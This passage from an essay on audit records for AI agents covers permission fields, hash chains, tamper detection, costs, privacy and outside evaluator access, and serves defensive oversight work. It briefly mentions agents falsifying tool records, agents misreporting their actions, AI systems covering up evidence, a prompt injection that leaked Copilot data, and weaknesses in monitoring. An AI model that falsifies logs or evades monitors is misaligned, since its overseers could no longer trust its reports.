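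In the open projects, a regulator could search old discussions and also propose a permission field itself, with prototypes in two programming languages. If the maintainers asked for changes and then accepted it, the field was probably missing because nobody had made a workable proposal before. If they refused, the regulator could read who had objected and why, and ask lawmakers to require the field instead.

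## What would a record built for outside investigators contain, and what would it cost?

A regulator that proposes a permission field will soon have to decide what else investigators need. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the possible causes of an incident and work back to the records that would reveal them. They sort the causes into three groups:

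- system factors, such as the agent's training or standing instructions;
- contextual factors, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or bad information;
- cognitive errors, meaning visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

The shop's refund involved all three. The £100 limit existed only in the agent's instructions, the notes contained a stale entry, and the agent did not act on the difference between the two order numbers. If the shop corrected only the note, the next stale entry could cause the same mistake.

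To tell such causes apart, Ezell and colleagues want activity logs, documentation of the system, and details of its tools. An incident report would include a redacted log, the exact version of the agent, and a description of each tool. The companies would keep further records that investigators could request, including complete inputs and outputs, a history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it.

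Public accounts rarely contain that much detail. In 2025, researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. As Ezell and colleagues note, outsiders could not tell whether the model had confused the attacker's instructions with the user's, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Without the logs, they also could not judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

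An earlier proposal, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), focuses on who is responsible for an agent. It suggests attaching an identifier to an agent's requests. The identifier could link to an "agent card" listing the agent's goals, tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. Tool providers would keep logs too, so the shop's payment service would have its own record of which agent asked for the refund.

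An agent card describes what an agent may do in general, and Ezell and colleagues would also record how the agent got access to each tool. But if the agent used one login for all its refunds, neither the card nor the access record would show which of the shop's two permissions covered order A1010.

### Seven fields for every important action

The list below combines the two proposals and adds the authority behind each action. Its entries assume that the shop had put its refund tool behind a gateway, that the agent had to name a permission with every request, and that it named the recall permission for A1010.

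| Field | Entry for the refund | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | Support agent, version 14; the model that answered; run number | Which software acted? |
| Authority and its limits | Recall permission, issued by the manager; recalled goods only, up to £200 | On whose authority, and within what limit? |
| What the model saw | The customer's message about A1001; the stale note naming A1010, as it read that day | Where did the wrong order number come from? |
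| Action | Refund £140 on A1010 | What did the agent try to do? |
| Policy decision | Allowed under the recall rule; A1010 is a recalled kettle | Did anything check the request? |
| Human approval | Not required under this permission | Did a person agree to this refund? |
| Result | The payment service's confirmation number | Did the money move? |

The regulator could conclude that the agent had stayed within its limit but refunded an order the customer never mentioned. If the agent had named its ordinary permission instead, the gateway would have blocked the £140 refund.

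Naming a permission would also settle the harder case of the two kettle refunds that either manager's daily budget could have covered. The gateway would deduct each refund from the budget the agent named, so the budget in the record would always be the one charged.

The fields must use different values for "not required", "refused" and "not recorded". The record of an approval should come from the system where the manager clicked the button, because an agent's report of an approval is much weaker evidence. A search of the support notes could have a shorter entry than a payment, since Chan and colleagues suggest that logs might cover only actions above some level of importance.

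The list omits the model's reasoning, although it can help identify all three groups of causes. Many companies could not comply with a rule requiring it, because the model provider may not send them the text. A regulator could still require companies to keep whatever reasoning they receive.

### How a chain of hashes exposes an edit

A company under investigation has a reason to alter its records. Hashes, short codes that change whenever the data change, make alterations detectable. In a hash chain, each entry includes the previous entry's hash. If eᵢ is the text of entry i and H is the hash function, the hash of that entry is hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

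For three entries from the refund run, this works as follows:

1. The software records the search of the notes and calculates its hash, h₁.
2. It records the refund together with h₁, and calculates h₂ from both.
3. It records the reply to the customer together with h₂, and calculates h₃.

If someone later changes £140 to £60 in the refund entry, its hash will no longer match the h₂ stored with the reply. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source tool that keeps agents' records this way. Anyone with the file can check the hashes without the vendor's permission.

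But the shop has the file too. It could change the refund entry and recalculate h₂ and h₃, or delete the entry and reseal the rest, and the chain would show no fault. To make such changes detectable, a witness outside the shop has to store the number of entries and the latest hash at regular intervals. A rewritten chain would then end in the wrong hash. If the witness collects these every hour, the shop can still rewrite up to an hour of entries undetected.

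Making changes to stored records detectable takes very little extra storage. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that signs records in batches, chains the batches and sends regular checkpoints to separate storage. For batches of 256 records, this adds about 0.67 bytes per record. The prototype detected all 500 alterations that He and Yu made to stored data. The design assumes that the software creating and collecting the records is honest, so the tests did not cover records that were false when created.

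Like a digital signature, a chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every action. If the gateway recorded a manager's approval that never happened, the chain would preserve the false approval.

### Keeping the recorder away from the agent

The agent itself may write some false entries, as the falsified tool records in the Hugging Face transcripts showed. METR's *Updates* summarises an October 2026 post arguing that companies should treat tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

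Vispute and Kadam propose comparing the agent's account with records it cannot change. One program would sit between the agent and its tools and copy every request and response. Another would log each command before it ran, and a third would watch for changes to files. After the run, separate software would compare these logs with the agent's own record and score how well they agreed. In one of their examples, an agent reports searching the Montreal region when its request specified Ashburn.

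In the shop's case, the payment service's log already provides much of this protection, because neither the agent nor the shop can edit it. A log on the shop's own servers would protect against tampering by the agent but not by the shop's staff, so an investigator would want both logs.

Even separate recorders need testing. According to METR's summary, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks. An agent that finds such a weakness could act without leaving the evidence needed for a comparison.

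### What the 2026 proposals leave out

Several proposals from 2026 would improve the refund record in different ways. Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle, want to record why the agent took a step, what it concluded from the result and how its plan changed, all in a form that software can search. *TRACCIA* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company behind Traccia wants to turn ordinary traces into evidence for compliance. The company's software builds on OpenTelemetry, adds hashes and links the evidence to articles of the AI Act.

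| Proposal | What it would add | What an investigator might still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Vispute and Kadam's execution record | The agent's stated reasons; the chain of authority; identifiers of the passages it retrieved | Which of two permissions it used for A1010 |
| Halo-record | A chained entry for each tool call, model call and approval | The full arguments, which it keeps only as hashes and redacted summaries |
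| Traccia | A hashed trace organised by legal article | Facts that the article does not require |
| He and Yu's protocol | Signed batches and a way to detect missing records | Fields for prompts and approvals |

Vispute and Kadam come closest to recording authority, but their software does so only once, when the run begins. If both permissions were in force, the record could list both without linking either to the refund. Recording the permission with each action instead would fix this.

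The agent also supplies its own reasons, which may be rationalisations. Vispute and Kadam argue that such accounts are still useful, as doctors' case notes are. The comparison is only partly fair, because an investigator can question a doctor but can't question the agent in the same way.

He and Yu designed their protocol to supply telemetry to agents that run computer systems, but its most useful idea for investigators is a test for missing records. A search reports whether the relevant records are complete, cut short, altered or missing a section. If they are complete and contain no refund, the regulator can conclude that the trusted software recorded none. A refund could still have been made through a tool that the software doesn't monitor.

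### Would keeping everything cost too much?

Text takes up most of the storage. Suppose an agent makes 20 model calls in a run, and each adds 8 kB to the conversation. Logging the whole history with every call takes 8 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,680 kB, while logging only the additions takes 20 × 8 = 160 kB.

Suppose a large company has a million such runs a day and keeps the records for 183 days, roughly the AI Act's six-month minimum. He and Yu give typical prices of $0.10 to $0.50 per gigabyte to load logs into a cloud service and $0.005 per gigabyte to search them. Storage is usually a separate monthly charge, assumed in the table to be $0.02 per gigabyte.

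| | Whole history each time | Additions only |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 1,680 kB | 160 kB |
| 183 days of runs | 307 TB | 29 TB |
| Taking in 183 days of logs | $31,000–$154,000 | $2,900–$14,600 |
| Storage per month, once full | About $6,100 | About $590 |
| One search of everything | About $1,540 | About $150 |

Even the most expensive way of taking in the logs costs less than a tenth of a cent per run. The 20 model calls would process roughly 420,000 tokens of history, at about four characters per token. At an assumed $0.10 per million tokens, with no discount for repeated text, that would cost about four cents, or 50 times as much as taking in the logs, so a company that can afford to run the agent can probably afford to keep its records.

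Vispute and Kadam's estimate fits this pattern. For an invented ten-step investigation, they estimate that repeated snapshots of the agent's state would take up about 560 kB and their own record 25 to 130 kB. If each step added the same amount of data, that amount would be about 10 kB, and storing each addition once would take about 100 kB. Much of the saving may therefore come from not repeating the history, which a company could avoid in any format.

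If a log records only additions, an investigator can rebuild a prompt that the model never received, because some agents shorten or summarise old messages to make room for new ones. The software could store a 32-byte hash of the complete prompt for each call, so that the investigator could check the rebuilt version.

The fields other than the text cost even less. If each run included five important actions and each needed a 1 kB entry, six months of entries would total 915 GB and cost at most about $460 to ingest. The main expense is likely to be the time engineers spend connecting the approval button to the trace and turning the manager's permissions into rules that a gateway can check. That expense will vary too much between companies for one estimate to be useful.

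### Privacy, trade secrets and the risk of a breach

The stronger objection to keeping full records is that they are dangerous to hold. The refund record includes one customer's messages and another customer's order. Chan and colleagues warn that as people hand more tasks to agents, information about the agents could become almost the same as information about their users. A government could then watch people through a few companies that run agents for everyone.

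Storing the messages separately, with only their hashes in the trace, is a partial answer. If a customer has the right to have a message erased, the shop can also delete the text, and the hash chain will still pass the check because the message's hash remains in it. He and Yu treat long diagnostic text in a similar way.

A hash alone does not hide a short value. If order numbers consist of the letter A and four digits, there are only 10,000 of them, so anyone who has the hash of A1010 could recover the order number by hashing them all and comparing the results. The software should add a secret random value to each order number before hashing it, and store that value with the protected text.

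Redaction has the opposite problem, because it can remove too much. If software replaced every order number in the refund run with "[order]", nobody could see that the customer had asked about one order and the agent had refunded another. It would be better to give each order its own code and use it throughout, such as "order 1" for A1001 and "order 2" for A1010. Redaction can also miss sensitive text. Halo-record searches for common formats, so it could miss a customer's description of an illness in ordinary words.

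Access can also depend on need. Chan and colleagues distinguish how much detail a reader can see from how many records the reader can open. A regulator could begin with totals, such as the number of refunds above £100 under each permission. It could then examine coded records of the unusual refunds, and ask an independent adjudicator to release the customer's messages for A1010 alone. If the shop had encrypted the messages and left the key with a third party, neither the shop nor the regulator could bypass the adjudicator unnoticed. The shop would still have to keep the messages until the request arrived.

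Privacy and investigation conflict most directly over data retention. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible when a model provider has agreed to store nothing, and suggest restricting which customers qualify for such agreements. They also suggest that companies keep complete logs for an initial period, and keep them longer when an incident needs investigating or when an agent can make purchases or help with financial decisions. A refund agent that spends the shop's money seems a good candidate for the longer period.

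Trade secrets matter more for AI developers than for most shops. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. The shop has secrets too, such as which refunds need no approval, which would help a fraudster. But it could show these to a regulator with little risk of helping a rival.

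Any investigator who takes a copy of the record becomes another target for attackers. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that it considered near misses. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up charges. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case. It sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality so that a leak at one level doesn't necessarily expose everything (METR, 2026).

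Investigators can avoid holding copies by reading the records on the company's premises, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. That protects the data, but the company controls the investigators' time and tools.

### Negotiated access

Outsiders already get some non-public records by agreement. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which involved more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations. In October, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

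The terms of such agreements affect what the public learns. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the review relied entirely on the company's own internal report.

METR's October approach to risk assessment gives readers more warning, because METR may disclose whether a company has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of this right. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

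This is an improvement on a veto, and METR has used it to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can learn that METR disagrees, but they cannot check most of the evidence behind its broader assessment.

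OpenAI has agreed to narrower arrangements. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, will work inside the company for four months. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its access, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

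Negotiated access suits broad questions about a few large developers, where experts may need months to understand what they see. It would not help much in the refund case. Evaluators will not spend four months at each of thousands of shops, and a shop that expected embarrassment could decline.

### Seats, field lists and tests

Reserved seats on standards bodies would let public representatives point out a missing field earlier, before thousands of products adopted the standard. A regulator's engineer could object to a draft that had no field for recording human approval. But one seat has little voting power in a large group, and a regulator would have to pay someone to attend for years. Companies could also leave the new field empty unless a law required them to fill it in.

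A mandatory field list gives companies that duty. The seven fields above apply to any important action, whatever tool the agent uses. A list is also easy to enforce because software can detect an empty field, but useless entries are harder to detect. A company could write "support team" in every authority field and pass an automatic check.

A reconstruction test would catch that. The regulator would ask an outsider to answer set questions from the record alone, instead of checking whether the fields contain something. Vispute and Kadam plan a similar test to compare formats on 20 incidents. The questions cover why the agent took a certain step, why its plan changed, what evidence it relied on, whose authority it had and what information it saw.

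To test the shop's records, an examiner could stage ten small refunds that either permission would allow, choose the permission for each at random, and ask a second examiner to identify the permissions from the resulting records alone. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. The second examiner should also be allowed to say that the records are insufficient, because a confident guess would hide the missing information that the test is meant to find.

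The test lets companies choose their own formats, so it would not go out of date as quickly as a detailed list. But it would cost more to run. A company might also record more during the test than on an ordinary day, so the regulator would need to check a few live records for the same fields. Staged refunds may also miss rare failures, such as a gateway that stops recording when it is overloaded.

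Testing companies against claims about safety is also difficult. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify. A claim about whether a model might one day escape control is hard to verify in this way. It is much easier to check which permission covered a refund, because the examiner who staged the refund knows the answer.

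The list and the test would work best together. The law could require the seven fields for actions that spend money, change someone's records or affect their rights, and the test could show whether an investigator can answer questions from the entries. Much of the testing could happen at the companies that sell agent frameworks and gateways. If a gateway passed, thousands of shops could rely on the result, and a regulator would mainly need to check that each shop had entered its real permissions and sent its refunds through the gateway.
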